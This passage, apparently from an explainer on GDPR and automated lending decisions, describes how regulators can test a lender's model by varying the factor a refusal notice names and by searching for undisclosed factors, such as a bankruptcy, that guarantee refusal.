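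Under the GDPR, regulators can obtain all the information they need from a company, so they can run the model themselves as well as check the paperwork. They could vary the factor that a notice names as the main reason and see whether the decision changes. They could also look for factors that guarantee refusal but never appear in a notice, such as the bankruptcy with a score of zero. A fixed method makes these tests easier because an error found in one notice is likely to affect others, and the lender can then correct them all.
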